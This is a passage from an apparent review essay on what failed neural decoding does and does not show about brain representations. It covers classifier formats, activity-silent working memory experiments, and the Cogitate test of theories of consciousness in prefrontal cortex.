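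The fMRI result does not show that nonlinear codes are rare, because averaging can remove the information that a nonlinear classifier would need. Suppose a voxel contains 1,000 of the two-unit pairs, all signalling the same label. If exactly one unit is on in every pair, 1,000 units are on. If both units are on in some pairs and both are off in the others, at random, the number still averages 1,000 and typically varies by only about 32. Scanner noise would probably hide that difference, and the nonlinear classifier would do no better than the linear one. The recordings from individual regions are better evidence, but only about the trial types in that experiment.

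### The linear limit is a hypothesis about the reader

Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond linear regression*, agree that it matters whether later processing can use the information, but doubt that linear decoding measures this well. A linear classifier usually uses every neuron or voxel in a region, while a real neuron probably uses only a few and combines its inputs nonlinearly. The comparison with a downstream neuron fails entirely for MEG and EEG, because the experimenter reads signals from the whole brain and no brain region does.

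Ivanova and colleagues conclude that linear classifiers can both miss information that a neuron could extract nonlinearly and rely on differences that no neuron uses. The coarse biases that help to reveal orientation in V1 are an example of such differences.

Much of the nonlinear computation takes place in dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives its inputs. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) argues that information in the brain is therefore much more usable than a linear test suggests. For instance, a neuron that could multiply two inputs in one branch could solve the two-unit problem in a single step.

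Which formats are usable may depend on the decoder. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, draw a comparison with an encrypted file, which only someone with the key can read. The rest of a person's visual system is a specialised nonlinear decoder for the signals from that person's retina, so one could say that the retina represents objects for that person but not for an eavesdropper with a simpler decoder. Baker and colleagues also note that linear decoding may be too permissive, since most neurons connect to only a small share of the others and so cannot compute every weighted sum.

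A linear decoding experiment therefore tests two claims together: that the region has the information and that the information is in a linear format. If decoding fails, either claim could be false.

### What an unlimited decoder would find

A more powerful classifier can detect more formats, but its success may tell us little about what the region does. The reason is a theorem of information theory called the data processing inequality. Let S be the stimulus, R the response of the retina and L the response of a later visual area. If the later area receives information about the stimulus only through the retina, then

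I(S;L) ≤ I(S;R).

*Nonlinear multivariate analysis of Neurophysiological Signals* states that information "cannot be recovered after it has been degraded". Each stage of vision can rearrange, discard or blur what it receives, but it cannot add information about the stimulus. If a researcher can decode an object's category from inferior temporal cortex, the information that distinguishes that category was already in the retina.

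The theorem applies between two stages only if all the information passes through the earlier one. In the cortex, information often has other routes. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that about a third of all possible pairs of visual areas are connected, so information can reach a later area without passing through an earlier one. Successful decoding from IT therefore guarantees that the information was in the retina, but not that it was in every area in between. An area can also hold information about a picture that has already left the retina.

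The theorem also applies to a classifier's output, which is one more processing step and so cannot carry more information about the stimulus than the recording does. Decoding therefore gives a lower limit on the information in the recording. *Evaluation of Neuromorphic Spike Encoding of Sound Using Information Theory* (2022) points out that nobody can be sure of having found the best decoder. This means that a failed attempt gives no upper limit. In the two-unit example, the output of logistic regression carries no information about the label, even though the units carry one bit.

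If a perfect recording of the retina were fed into software that recognises objects in images as well as people do, the software would name the objects correctly. This would be no evidence that the retina recognises objects, because the recognition would take place in the software.

Researchers therefore face a trade-off. A restricted classifier may fail because the information is in a format it cannot read, so its failure is ambiguous. Removing the restriction makes success uninformative, because the classifier could then succeed even if the information were as tangled as it is in the retina.

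Invented numbers can illustrate the possible size of the effect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a visual area represents object category in a format the brain can use. If it uses that format, a linear classifier succeeds 60% of the time and an unrestricted one 99% of the time. If it does not, the linear classifier succeeds 5% of the time, but the unrestricted one still succeeds 90% of the time because most visual areas contain the information in some form.

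| | Linear classifier | Unrestricted classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a usable representation after success | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Probability of a usable representation after failure | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The unrestricted classifier is better for showing that information is absent, and the linear one is better for showing that it is in a usable format. But the figures for the unrestricted classifier depend on having far more data than a real experiment provides.

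Ivanova and colleagues propose that researchers measure how complex a classifier has to be to succeed, rather than treat the choice as linear or nonlinear. The simpler the classifier that succeeds, the more likely later areas are to use the information. A classifier needs to compute only one product to decode the two units, so their code is much closer to linear than one that requires a full model of object recognition.

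They also recommend plotting accuracy against the amount of training data, which is especially useful after decoding fails. If accuracy is still rising when the data run out, the classifier may have needed more trials. If accuracy has stayed at chance over a wide range of training set sizes, more data of the same kind are unlikely to help, and the researcher should look for another format or take more seriously the possibility that the information is absent.

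### When the label is not the brain's variable

So far we have assumed that the researcher chose the right label to look for, but the brain may divide up the world differently.

*Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* illustrates the problem with a simulation that uses numbers instead of brain data. The stimuli were the numbers from 0 to 99,999. Each number's 17 binary digits represented voxels, and its five decimal digits represented the features a researcher might use to describe the stimulus. Using 90% of the numbers, the simulation fitted linear regressions to predict each binary digit from the decimal digits. It then predicted the binary patterns of the remaining 10,000 numbers and ranked all the actual test patterns by their similarity to each prediction.

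On average, the correct pattern ranked higher than about 70% of the test patterns, where chance is 50%. The code was binary by construction, so a similar result from a brain would not show that the region encodes decimal digits. The method worked because a number's binary and decimal digits are systematically related. For example, the highest binary digit is 1 for every number from 65,536 up, so it is always 1 when the first decimal digit is 7, 8 or 9.

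The same code can also produce a misleading failure. Suppose a researcher records the 17 binary digits without noise and trains linear classifiers to detect different properties of the number. A linear classifier can perfectly separate numbers of at least 50,000 from smaller ones, because a number is a weighted sum of its binary digits, with weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It can also perfectly separate odd numbers from even ones, using the last binary digit alone. But a standard linear classifier is only about 52% accurate at detecting whether the hundreds digit is even. With 400 test trials, the researcher would report a null result about four times out of five.

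Although nothing in the code corresponds to the hundreds digit, she would be wrong to conclude that the code lacks the information, since the binary digits specify the number exactly. A more flexible classifier could extract the hundreds digit, but only by converting binary to decimal itself. If she had used the binary digits as her labels, the linear classifier would have worked every time.

When the relation between two sets of variables is arbitrary, even a flexible classifier cannot generalise to new items. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* discusses a 2016 study in which Fernandino and colleagues described words by ratings for colour, motion, sound, shape and action. A model based on these ratings could identify new words from activity in regions that process meaning, with a mean accuracy of 61%, but it failed in regions that process the visual form of words.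 Those regions presumably respond differently to different words, but a word's spelling is almost unrelated to the colour or sound of the thing it names. The failure is therefore evidence that the regions do not organise words by these ratings, but it is not evidence that they cannot tell the words apart.

In ordinary experiments, the right variables may not have names. Ivanova and colleagues describe neurons that researchers had classed as responding to faces but that responded more strongly to certain artificial images than to natural pictures of faces. A model using features from an artificial neural network also predicted responses in the fusiform face area better than models based on labels did. If a label fits the brain's variable only loosely, decoding may work moderately well in one experiment and fail in the next simply because the label and the variable no longer overlap in the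 second set of pictures.

One precaution is to test several sets of variables drawn from competing theories. Another is to show each stimulus more than once and measure how consistently the region responds. Researchers already use this consistency to estimate a ceiling, the best score any model could reach given the noise, and it can also help explain a failure. If a region responds consistently to each stimulus and differently to different stimuli, the recording contains information about the stimuli even when the label cannot be decoded, and the researcher should question her label and classifier. If responses to the same stimulus vary as much as responses to different ones, she has little reason to blame either until she has better data.

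## Memories that vanish from decodable activity and return

A researcher who fails to decode something usually has no independent way to check whether the brain held it. Working memory, the ability to keep information in mind for a few seconds and use it, is an exception. Suppose a person sees a word, waits through a delay during which no classifier can decode it, and then answers a question about it correctly. Their brain must have held the word throughout the delay. The prior probability of the representation, p, is then close to 1, and the null result is evidence only about where the brain keeps the word and in what form.

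Lewis-Peacock, Drysdale and colleagues (2012), in *Neural Evidence for a Distinction between Short-term Memory and the Focus of Attention*, reported memories that vanished from decodable activity and returned. Nine people in an fMRI scanner first remembered one item at a time, either a word, a pronounceable non-word or a pair of tilted lines. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the three kinds of item apart from brain activity recorded while people held them in mind. In the main task, each trial showed two items of different kinds, then a cue indicated which one the first question would be about. After that question, a second cue was equally likely to pick the same item or the other one, so people had to remember both until then.

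The classifier's evidence for the kind of item missing from a trial served as the baseline. Before the first cue, evidence for both items was well above baseline. After the cue, evidence for the uncued item fell until it was indistinguishable from baseline. If the second cue picked that item, evidence for it rose again and evidence for the other item fell to baseline. People answered 88% of the questions correctly on these trials, compared with 93% when both cues picked the same item.

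The start of each trial is a good positive control because the same classifier detected both items at once in the same person, a few seconds before it failed to detect one of them. But an item outside attention might leave a fainter trace, and this control does not test whether the classifier could detect one.

The uncued item might also have changed format after the cue. Lewis-Peacock and colleagues tested this by training a new classifier on activity from just after the cue to identify the uncued item's category. It failed too, but with only 72 trials from each of the nine people, it could easily have missed a weak trace. The researchers concluded that sustained activity reflects what a person is attending to, and that the brain keeps other memories in some passive form, perhaps in temporary changes to synapses.

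### How synapses could hold a memory

Neurons signal to one another at synapses. When a spike arrives, calcium flows into the end of the sending neuron and triggers the release of a chemical that excites the receiving neuron. Some of the calcium can linger, so the next spike releases more of the chemical than usual. A recently active synapse is therefore stronger for a short time, even if the neuron has stopped firing. Neuroscientists call this kind of storage activity-silent because the information lies in the strength of the connections rather than in ongoing firing.

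A toy model shows how such a memory could disappear from a recording and return. Group A prefers left-tilted gratings and group B right-tilted ones. Each neuron receives an outside input I, plus input from its own group equal to w times the group's firing rate r. The rate settles where

r = I + wr, which gives r = I/(1 − w).

Normally w is 0.2 in both groups. A left-tilted grating makes group A fire strongly, and the lingering calcium raises its w to 0.5. Then the grating disappears and both groups receive the same weak background input. Later, a pulse drives both groups equally hard.

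| | w | Firing rate with background input (I = 1) | Firing rate during the pulse (I = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.5 | 2 | 20 |
| Group B | 0.2 | 1.25 | 12.5 |

Before the pulse, the groups differ by 0.75 spikes per second, which noise could easily hide. During the pulse, they differ by 7.5 spikes per second. The pulse carries no information about the grating, so the difference must come from the synapses.

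"Silent" is a relative term here. If neurons receive any background input, the stronger synapses slightly change their firing, and a sensitive enough recording could detect the change.

Fading is a harder problem for the idea. If the extra synaptic strength decays with a time constant of 1.5 seconds, only about 0.03% of it is left after 12 seconds, the time between the two cues in the experiment by Lewis-Peacock and colleagues. To hold a memory that long, the brain would need longer-lasting changes or occasional bursts of firing to refresh the synapses.

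### Magnetic pulses

Rose, LaRocque and colleagues (2016), in *Reactivation of Latent Working Memories with Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, looked for silent memories using transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse that makes the neurons beneath it fire. They used the two-cue task with words, faces and directions of motion, recorded EEG, and gave a single pulse two to three seconds after the first cue.

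As in the fMRI experiment, decoding of the uncued item fell to baseline after the cue. The pulse briefly restored it, with a Bayes factor of 3.64 in favour of a real effect. The recovery was larger and lasted longer when the pulse hit a region that preferred the uncued item's category, but decoding also recovered somewhat when the pulse hit a region that preferred another category.

Another experiment, with different participants, added a second pulse after the second cue, when participants no longer needed the uncued item. The first pulse again made the uncued item decodable (Bayes factor 9.8), but the second did not (Bayes factor 3.4 in favour of no effect). Rose and colleagues inferred that memories people may still need are in a different state from memories they have dropped.

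But the second pulse also came later in the trial, so the trace might have faded with time. Fulvio and Postle (2020) identified this confound, ran a follow-up, and stated their conclusion in the paper's title, *Cognitive Control, Not Time, Determines the Status of Items in Working Memory*.

The classifier in these experiments identified only the category of an item, so the pulse might have revived a general state of thinking about faces rather than the memory of a particular face. The last experiment therefore tested behaviour. On 20% of trials, the test item matched the uncued memory, and the correct response was to reject it. People wrongly accepted it more often after a pulse than without one, but only on the first question, when the uncued item was still relevant (Bayes factor 3.48). This suggests the pulse revived something specific to the item. But most of the Bayes factors in these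 experiments are not far above 3, so the evidence is only moderately strong.

### Visual impulses

In *Dynamic hidden states underlying working-memory-guided behavior*, Wolff, Jochim and colleagues (2017) used a bright, meaningless image instead of a magnetic pulse. They compare the method to sonar, which uses the echo of a known sound to map the sea floor. If the image is the same on every trial but the brain's response to it depends on what the person is remembering, the response contains information about the memory.

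In their first experiment, 30 people saw two gratings and then a cue that showed which one they would have to recall and which they could forget. The impulse came 1.1 seconds after the cue appeared. The researchers compared the pattern of voltages across the scalp on each trial with the patterns on the other trials, and checked whether patterns became less alike as the difference between the remembered orientations grew. They could decode the cued orientation from about 150 to 400 milliseconds after the impulse, but found no sign of the uncued orientation in the response.

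In the second experiment, 19 people remembered both gratings and knew which one they would be asked about first. Before the impulse, decoding of the grating they would need later had dropped to chance, while the one they needed first was still decodable. Both could be decoded from the response to the impulse, although the evidence was weaker for the one needed later (p = 0.045 for the average over the response). After people had answered the first question, the remaining grating could be decoded from the response to a second impulse, but the one they no longer needed could not be decoded reliably.

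Unlike Rose and colleagues, Wolff and colleagues do not think their impulse reactivated the memory. They think it exposes the state of the network without changing what the network stores. A classifier trained on responses to the gratings could not decode the responses to the impulse. In a separate experiment with 20 people, the impulse had no measurable effect on how well they remembered.

In both perturbation studies, decoding first failed and later succeeded. The success shows that the brain still held the information, which the behaviour had already established. The claim that the memory was silent depends on the earlier failure. *Premembering Experience*, a 2019 review, points out that the impulse method is in theory sensitive to any change in the state of the system, including ordinary firing. Decoding the memory after an impulse therefore can't show that it was silent before.

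### An active memory that is hard to detect

Schneegans and Bays (2017), in *Restoration of fMRI Decodability Does Not Imply Latent Working Memory States*, asked whether ordinary sustained firing could produce the same pattern. Their test case was a 2016 experiment by Sprague, Ester and Serences, in which people remembered the locations of a red and a blue disc for 16 seconds. The trace of each location in the scans weakened over the delay. Halfway through, a coloured cue showed which disc mattered, and the trace of that disc's location strengthened again. The cue carried no information about location, so Sprague and colleagues inferred that the added information had come from a silent store.

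Schneegans and Bays built a model with no silent store. It has one population of neurons for red and one for blue, each covering the whole visual field. The activation a at each point follows

τ da/dt = −a + h + s + g + ξ,

where τ sets the speed of change, h is the resting level, s is input from the screen, g is input from the rest of the model and ξ is noise. Neighbouring points excite each other and distant ones inhibit each other, so a disc leaves a peak of activity that sustains itself after the disc disappears. The red and blue peaks also inhibit each other.

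A blue cue raises the input to the whole blue population equally. The existing blue peak grows and suppresses the red one, which collapses. When the cue ends, the blue peak remains slightly stronger than before because it no longer has a competitor. The researchers turned the model's activity into simulated fMRI data with 1,000 voxels, applied the original experiment's analysis, and reproduced both the decline and the recovery. The slow decline was largely an artefact of the blood response, since the model's activity had settled within a second of the discs disappearing.

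The simulation shows that a return of decodability does not by itself establish silent storage. However, Schneegans and Bays adjusted the parameters by hand to fit the data, and their result was only a partial loss followed by a recovery. The location of the cued disc remained decodable throughout the delay, whereas Lewis-Peacock and colleagues found a drop to baseline. A weaker peak or a noisier scanner might account for the difference. *Neural mechanisms of attending to items in working memory* (2019) also describes a model with synaptic storage that reproduces the results of both perturbation methods, so a model's fit to the data does little to settle the dispute.

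In *Pinging the brain with visual impulses reveals electrically active, not activity-silent, working memories*, Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2021) reanalysed Wolff and colleagues' recordings. They measured the power of the alpha rhythm, which cycles about ten times a second, instead of the raw voltage used in the original analysis, and could decode the unattended grating throughout the delay before the impulse. They could not decode gratings that people had been told to forget, which makes it less likely that the new method detects gratings whether or not people are remembering them.

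They also found hints of the unattended grating in the voltage. When they pooled all the trials and smoothed the data, the result just missed significance (p = 0.06). They then used decoding from early in the delay to separate good recording sessions from poor ones. In the good sessions, they could decode the unattended grating throughout the delay, including just before the impulse (p = 0.039), but could not decode forgotten gratings. They attributed the original null result to low statistical power.

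In a *Correction*, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) withdrew the original article's statement that the impulse revived memories only in the sessions with good early decoding. The way they had set the baseline was flawed. The statement would have tied the revival closely to an active trace, but the evidence for an active trace before the impulse does not depend on it.

Barbosa and colleagues raise another difficulty for the silent account. In existing models, firing strengthens synapses whether or not the person will need the memory. A forgotten grating should therefore leave much the same synaptic trace as an unattended one, but the impulse revealed only the unattended one. This result is easy to explain if the brain keeps a weak active code only for memories the person still needs. A defender of silent storage has to add a process that quickly erases the synaptic trace.

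The alpha result is the strongest part of the reanalysis, but it may not hold for all kinds of memory. *Maintenance of color memoranda in activity-quiescent working memory states* (2024) reports a preregistered experiment with coloured discs. The response to the impulse revealed both the cued and the uncued colour, but alpha power showed a sustained trace of only the cued one. The brain may store colours and orientations differently, or the alpha trace of the uncued colour may have been too weak to detect.

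### What a better measurement should find

An unattended memory could also be fully active in a different place or format. In an fMRI study described in *Theoretical distinction between functional states in working memory* (2020), Christophel and colleagues decoded unattended items from the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe, and the frontal eye fields. They decoded attended items from a wider network that included early visual areas. A researcher who looked only in the visual areas would have seen the unattended item disappear.

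The three possibilities lead to different predictions.

| How the brain holds the unattended item | More data, same classifier and region | New classifier or another region | Variability between trials after a neutral pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| In synapses | accuracy stays at or near chance | accuracy stays at or near chance | rises |
| In weak activity of the usual format | accuracy rises above chance | accuracy rises above chance | falls |
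| In activity of another format or region | accuracy can stay at chance | accuracy rises above chance | no clear prediction |

Under the first two columns of predictions, successful decoding counts against silent storage, while failed decoding supports it only as far as the experiment was sensitive. But successful decoding may not refute silent storage, because stronger synapses combined with background firing would also leave a faint trace in activity, as in the toy model. Researchers would then have to find out whether the brain relies on the faint activity or on the synapses.

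The test in the last column does not depend on a failure to decode. Barbosa and colleagues simulated both kinds of storage. A pulse made activity vary more from trial to trial in a network with fading synaptic traces, because the memory returned on only some trials, and vary less in a network with an active memory. In the human recordings, variability fell after a visual impulse and rose after a magnetic pulse.

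The visual impulse may therefore make an active memory easier to decode by reducing noise or strengthening its signal, while the magnetic pulse may recover information from synapses. This would fit the behavioural results, in which the magnetic pulse caused memory errors and the visual impulse had no measurable effect. But Barbosa and colleagues caution that small shifts of the coil between trials could also have raised the variability.

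*Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* (2021) reports recordings of single neurons in patients that stopped firing for a remembered picture and later became active again. This could be a sign of silent storage in the medial temporal lobe. But neurons elsewhere could also have kept firing and passed the information back, so the silence of the recorded cells does not establish that activity for the picture had stopped throughout the brain.

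In *Behaviorally Irrelevant Feature Matching Increases Neural and Behavioral Working Memory Readout*, Karabay, Wolff and colleagues (2025) describe the debate as ongoing and list both explanations of the method: perturbed networks and a clearer signal from active neurons. Two of them helped introduce the visual impulse experiments. *Neural mechanisms of learned suppression*, also from 2025, reports that a remembered location could be decoded continuously from EEG when the memory task was the only task. In a later session that included more than the memory task, decoding with the same model returned to baseline and stayed there until a neutral display appeared. Either explanation could account for this.

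### Visual cortex under distraction

Memories can also stop being decodable in one region while remaining decodable in another. In one fMRI experiment, ten people remembered the orientation of a grating for 11 seconds. The screen stayed blank during the delay in the first half of the experiment and showed pictures of faces or gazebos in the second half. People did about equally well in both halves, with 75% and 77% correct. In the early visual areas, V1 to V4, a classifier could decode the remembered orientation when the screen was blank but not when it showed the distracting pictures. In the superior intraparietal sulcus, decoding worked in both conditions.

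The distracting pictures drive visual cortex strongly, so they might have masked a memory that was still there. To test this, the researchers used an unusually well-matched positive control. They showed eight of the same people a real grating with the same distracting pictures, making the grating faint enough that its signal was no stronger than the memory's. The classifier decoded the grating's orientation from V1 to V4 as well with the pictures as without them. The match was not perfect, because the grating remained visible alone in the gaps between pictures.

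Xu, a psychologist at Harvard, argued in 2017 that prefrontal and parietal regions contribute more than sensory areas to storing visual memories. On this view, the memory signals in visual cortex are feedback from storage elsewhere. If people can remember a grating just as well after the signal in visual cortex disappears, they presumably do not need that signal.

A 2019 study complicated this argument by finding that early visual cortex could represent a remembered orientation and a new one on the screen at the same time. In its second experiment, distraction weakened the memory signal in visual cortex but also worsened people's recall, as one would expect if they relied on that signal. Later work found that distraction slightly shifted people's memories, and that matching shifts in early visual cortex, but not in other regions, predicted their errors.

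The memory might also survive distraction in a changed format. In the conference abstract *Distracted but not defeated*, Wennberg, Adam and Serences (2025) describe a continuing debate over whether memories change format within early visual areas or the brain moves them to frontal and parietal regions. As the title indicates, they favour a change in the voxel patterns. If they are right, a classifier trained on undistracted memories could fail even though the information never left visual cortex.

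The ten people from the first experiment returned for another session. The only difference was that trials with and without distracting pictures came in random order, so nobody could tell in advance whether pictures would appear. This time the classifier could decode the remembered orientation from V1 to V4 in both conditions, with no significant difference between them. The researchers suggested that people had relied less on visual cortex in the earlier session because they knew the pictures were coming. If so, the earlier null result does not show that visual cortex cannot hold a memory while new images arrive.

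## The dispute over failed decoding from the prefrontal cortex

Two prominent theories of consciousness make different predictions about what a classifier should find in the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain's frontal lobes. According to global workspace theory, specialised parts of the brain process most information unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when a network of neurons with long-range connections amplifies it and broadcasts it to the rest of the brain, an event called ignition. Many of these neurons lie in the prefrontal cortex, and the pattern of active and inactive neurons determines what the person is conscious of. Dehaene (2026), one of the theory's main developers, therefore predicts in the lecture *Bref historique des recherches sur la conscience* that the workspace contains a complete neural code for anything a person is conscious of, even if they don't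 have to report it. Integrated information theory instead identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself. Its proponents think that densely connected areas at the back of the brain are best suited to this, so a person could see a face without any contribution from the prefrontal cortex.

If a person consciously sees something that a classifier can't decode from their prefrontal cortex, that is a problem for workspace theory, provided the failure shows the information is absent.

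### The Cogitate experiment

The Cogitate Consortium, a group of researchers committed to neither theory, designed a test together with proponents of both. Everyone agreed on the predictions and the criteria for passing or failing before the results were known, and only neutral teams collected and analysed the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results from 256 participants: 120 in fMRI scanners, 102 in MEG and 34 epilepsy patients with intracranial electrodes.

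Participants saw one image at a time in the centre of the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Each image showed a face, an object, a letter or a "false font" (a meaningless letter-like shape), viewed from the front, left or right. In some blocks they watched for a particular face and a particular object, so letters and false fonts were irrelevant. In other blocks they watched for a particular letter and a particular false font instead. Orientation was never relevant to the task.

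A theory passed the decoding test only if both category and orientation could be decoded from the areas it considered important. Category had to be decodable for at least one pair, such as faces and objects, and orientation for at least one category. The researchers trained the category classifiers on images irrelevant to the task and tested them on relevant ones, and vice versa, so that a classifier could not succeed just by detecting the task. They used a third of the fMRI and MEG data to refine their methods and reported results from the rest.

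| | Intracranial electrodes | MEG | fMRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the decoding analysis | 29 | 65 | 73 |
| Face or object, posterior cortex (chance 50%) | over 95% | above chance | about 75% |
| Face or object, prefrontal cortex (chance 50%) | about 70% | above chance | about 60% |
| Face orientation, posterior cortex (chance 33%) | about 95% | about 75% | about 45% |
| Face orientation, prefrontal cortex (chance 33%) | not above chance | about 35% | not above chance |
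| Bayes factor for face orientation in prefrontal cortex | 5.1 to 8.7 for absence | about 11,900 for presence | 3 to 71.5 for absence in 34–55% of voxels |

The intracranial and MEG figures for orientation in posterior cortex come from averages of several trials, which are easier to classify than single trials. In the fMRI data, 1–9% of prefrontal voxels gave evidence that orientation information was present, others gave evidence that it was absent, and the rest were inconclusive.

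The MEG result has by far the largest Bayes factor, even though its accuracy is only two points above chance, because even a tiny effect can be reliable in 65 people. The effect may not come from the prefrontal cortex, though. Researchers have to estimate where an MEG signal originates, and signals from visual areas can leak into the estimate for frontal ones. Ferrante and colleagues could not rule this out.

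The supplement to *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025) reports that no method detected the orientation of stimuli in the other categories in the prefrontal cortex. However, the Bayes factors for its absence in the MEG data were only 2.0 to 2.8, which is inconclusive by the usual standard.

The results for objects suggest that decoding can fail even when the information is present. Intracranial classifiers could not decode an object's orientation from posterior cortex, and fMRI classifiers could not decode it from anywhere in the brain. The supplement reports that orientation could be decoded from posterior cortex with MEG, although the main article describes it as undecodable there. If the MEG result is right, the other two methods missed information that was present. Similarly, the intracranial analysis found information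 in posterior cortex about which object, letter or false font a person was seeing, but not about which face. Few researchers would conclude from this that posterior cortex does not distinguish between faces.

### Which doubts the design answers

Weak stimuli cannot explain the failure to decode orientation from the prefrontal cortex. The images were clear, central and visible for up to 1.5 seconds. In a separate experiment, a surprise memory test confirmed that people had been aware of the images, including the irrelevant ones.

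Low statistical power is also an unlikely explanation, at least for fMRI. Category accuracy was about 25 points above chance in posterior cortex and 10 points above chance in prefrontal cortex, so the prefrontal effect was 40% as large. Face orientation accuracy was 12 points above chance in posterior cortex, so the same ratio would put prefrontal accuracy at about 38%, or five points above chance. With 73 people each seeing 128 non-target faces, an effect of that size would probably be detectable. This rough calculation suggests that any orientation signal in prefrontal cortex is weaker, relative to the category signal there, than the one in posterior cortex.

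The three methods also compensate for some of each other's weaknesses. MEG and intracranial electrodes can detect a brief signal that fMRI would blur, and fMRI covers places where no patient had an electrode. Electrode coverage was good for such a study, with 576 electrodes in the prefrontal areas and 583 in the posterior ones. But there were only about 20 prefrontal electrodes per patient, placed for clinical reasons.

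Decoding orientation from posterior areas is a positive control for much of the experiment, but it doesn't show that the same instruments could detect a prefrontal code for orientation, because neurons in the two regions may be arranged differently. In a reply in the supplement, Dehaene argues that a prefrontal code involves millions of neurons, and that neurons with different preferences are mixed together instead of clustered as they are in posterior areas. Each large intracranial electrode combines the signals of tens of thousands of neurons. All three methods could therefore miss the code for the same reason, much as scans of the macaque face patches missed face identity.

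The same methods decoded category from the prefrontal cortex itself, which gives Ferrante and colleagues a better control than posterior cortex. This shows that prefrontal neurons are not so thoroughly mixed that the methods can't detect anything there. But neurons that distinguish faces from objects could be more clustered than neurons that distinguish left from right, just as neurons that distinguish viewpoints were more clustered than neurons that distinguish identities in one of the face patches.

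How much the failure counts therefore still depends on m, the probability that a prefrontal code for orientation would leave a trace these methods can read. If the code is initially as likely to exist as not, the largest intracranial Bayes factor, 8.65 in favour of absence, lowers its probability to 0.17 when m is 0.9 but only to 0.45 when m is 0.2.

### How the two camps read the results

In another lecture, *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, Dehaene (2026) calls the failure to decode orientation and identity unsurprising, given the coarse resolution of the recordings. He points to experiments that recorded from single prefrontal neurons in monkeys. In one, researchers could decode which of 10 to 15 pictures the animal was seeing, even when the pictures changed ten times a second and the animal had no task. If human prefrontal neurons are similar, the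 code probably exists and m is low.

He also argues that the successful decoding of faces and objects matters more than the failures. This follows if m is low, since an insensitive test often misses information that is present but rarely gives a false positive. However, the leaders of both theories had agreed before data collection that this combination of methods was the most powerful and conclusive available. If the methods were unlikely to detect a prefrontal code for orientation, finding one should not have been a condition for passing the test.

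Dehaene's reply in the supplement also suggests that people may never have been aware of orientation, because it was always irrelevant to the task. Workspace theory would then predict no prefrontal code for it. This defence differs from the claim that the code was there but too fine to detect. Ferrante and colleagues think orientation was clearly part of what people experienced. An experiment could help settle the matter by asking people what they had noticed, as long as it did not make orientation relevant in advance.

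The consortium also tested whether the prefrontal cortex ignites a second time when an image disappears, as workspace theory was expected to predict. In the main intracranial analysis, none of 655 prefrontal electrodes responded in this way. This finding has a stronger positive control than the null result for orientation, because many prefrontal electrodes responded when the same images appeared. The analysis also detected responses to both appearance and disappearance in ten electrodes in visual areas. Dehaene replies that people may have stopped attending to an image before it vanished.

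Dehaene describes a follow-up experiment by Lepauvre and colleagues that tested this idea by having people make a decision about a sound while they saw the same kinds of images. The appearance of an image delayed their response to the sound, even when the image was not a target, but its disappearance had very little effect. This supports Dehaene's claim that the images occupied the workspace only briefly, but it doesn't show whether people noticed orientation.

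The theory's proponents also published a separate reply, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*. They count several results as confirmed predictions, including a brief ignition 200 to 800 milliseconds after an image appears, although the window agreed in advance was 300 to 500 milliseconds. They also object that every image was clearly visible, so the study could not compare conscious with unconscious processing, which is the theory's main subject. The same objection applies to successful decoding from posterior cortex. Visual neurons respond selectively even under anaesthesia, so decoding an image there does not show that posterior cortex makes it conscious.

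The proponents of integrated information theory, Boly, Koch and Tononi, read the same failures as support for their view that the prefrontal cortex is unnecessary. In their part of the supplement, they also cite an fMRI classifier that distinguished letters from false fonts across tasks in posterior cortex but not in prefrontal cortex. They point out that adding prefrontal data to posterior data did not improve decoding in the intracranial or MEG recordings.

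The last result does little to show which theory is right, because workspace theory also predicts it. If prefrontal neurons broadcast information that posterior areas already hold, their activity gives a classifier no new information. In the intracranial data, posterior accuracy was also above 95% for faces and objects, which left almost no room for improvement. In fMRI, where there was more room, adding prefrontal areas raised accuracy by one or two points, but the researchers had agreed not to treat fMRI as critical for this test.

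The study also produced null results that count against integrated information theory. It did not find the sustained synchrony that the theory predicted between areas at the back of the brain. Boly, Koch and Tononi suggest that there were too few electrodes, which is a reasonable objection because only 12 were in V1 or the neighbouring area V2. Information about face orientation in posterior cortex also faded after half a second, although the face stayed on the screen. They suggest that tiny eye movements may have shifted the image onto different neurons. Supporters of both theories therefore attribute unfavourable null results to the measurements, and both may be right.

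According to the consortium, the decoding failures in the prefrontal cortex may mean that this region broadcasts only some conscious content, such as abstract categories, and not finer details. Its role would then be more limited than in workspace theory. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) add in *Beyond Cortical Signatures* that such a test challenges a prediction and not a single theory. Some higher-order theories, which hold that a perception becomes conscious when another mental state represents it, also place visual content in the prefrontal cortex.

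Other studies have not settled the dispute. Stockart and colleagues judge that intracranial studies as a whole are broadly consistent with conscious perception being based in sensory areas beyond the primary ones. The consortium's data are now open to other researchers, who can try different classifiers and priors. *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* describes the combined MEG and EEG recordings, and *An open-access multi-site fMRI dataset for investigating conscious visual perception* describes the fMRI scans. A new analysis could find a weak signal that the first one missed, but it cannot separate signals from different neurons that the instruments had already combined.

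### Pointers instead of copies

The philosopher Ned Block thinks both sides give decoding too much weight. In *What does decoding from the PFC reveal about consciousness?* (2024), he argues that the prefrontal cortex could be essential to consciousness without holding a copy of what a person sees. It could instead hold a pointer, which in computing is the stored address of some data. On this view, visual areas hold the details of a face, and a prefrontal pointer marks those details as available. Another system can then follow the pointer to retrieve them, for example to describe the face.

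Some higher-order theorists had already adopted this idea, and Block suggests that workspace theorists could do the same. *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020), a summary of workspace theory, seems compatible with this idea. It describes ignition as amplifying and sustaining a representation so that other processors can access the information, which does not obviously require a second copy.

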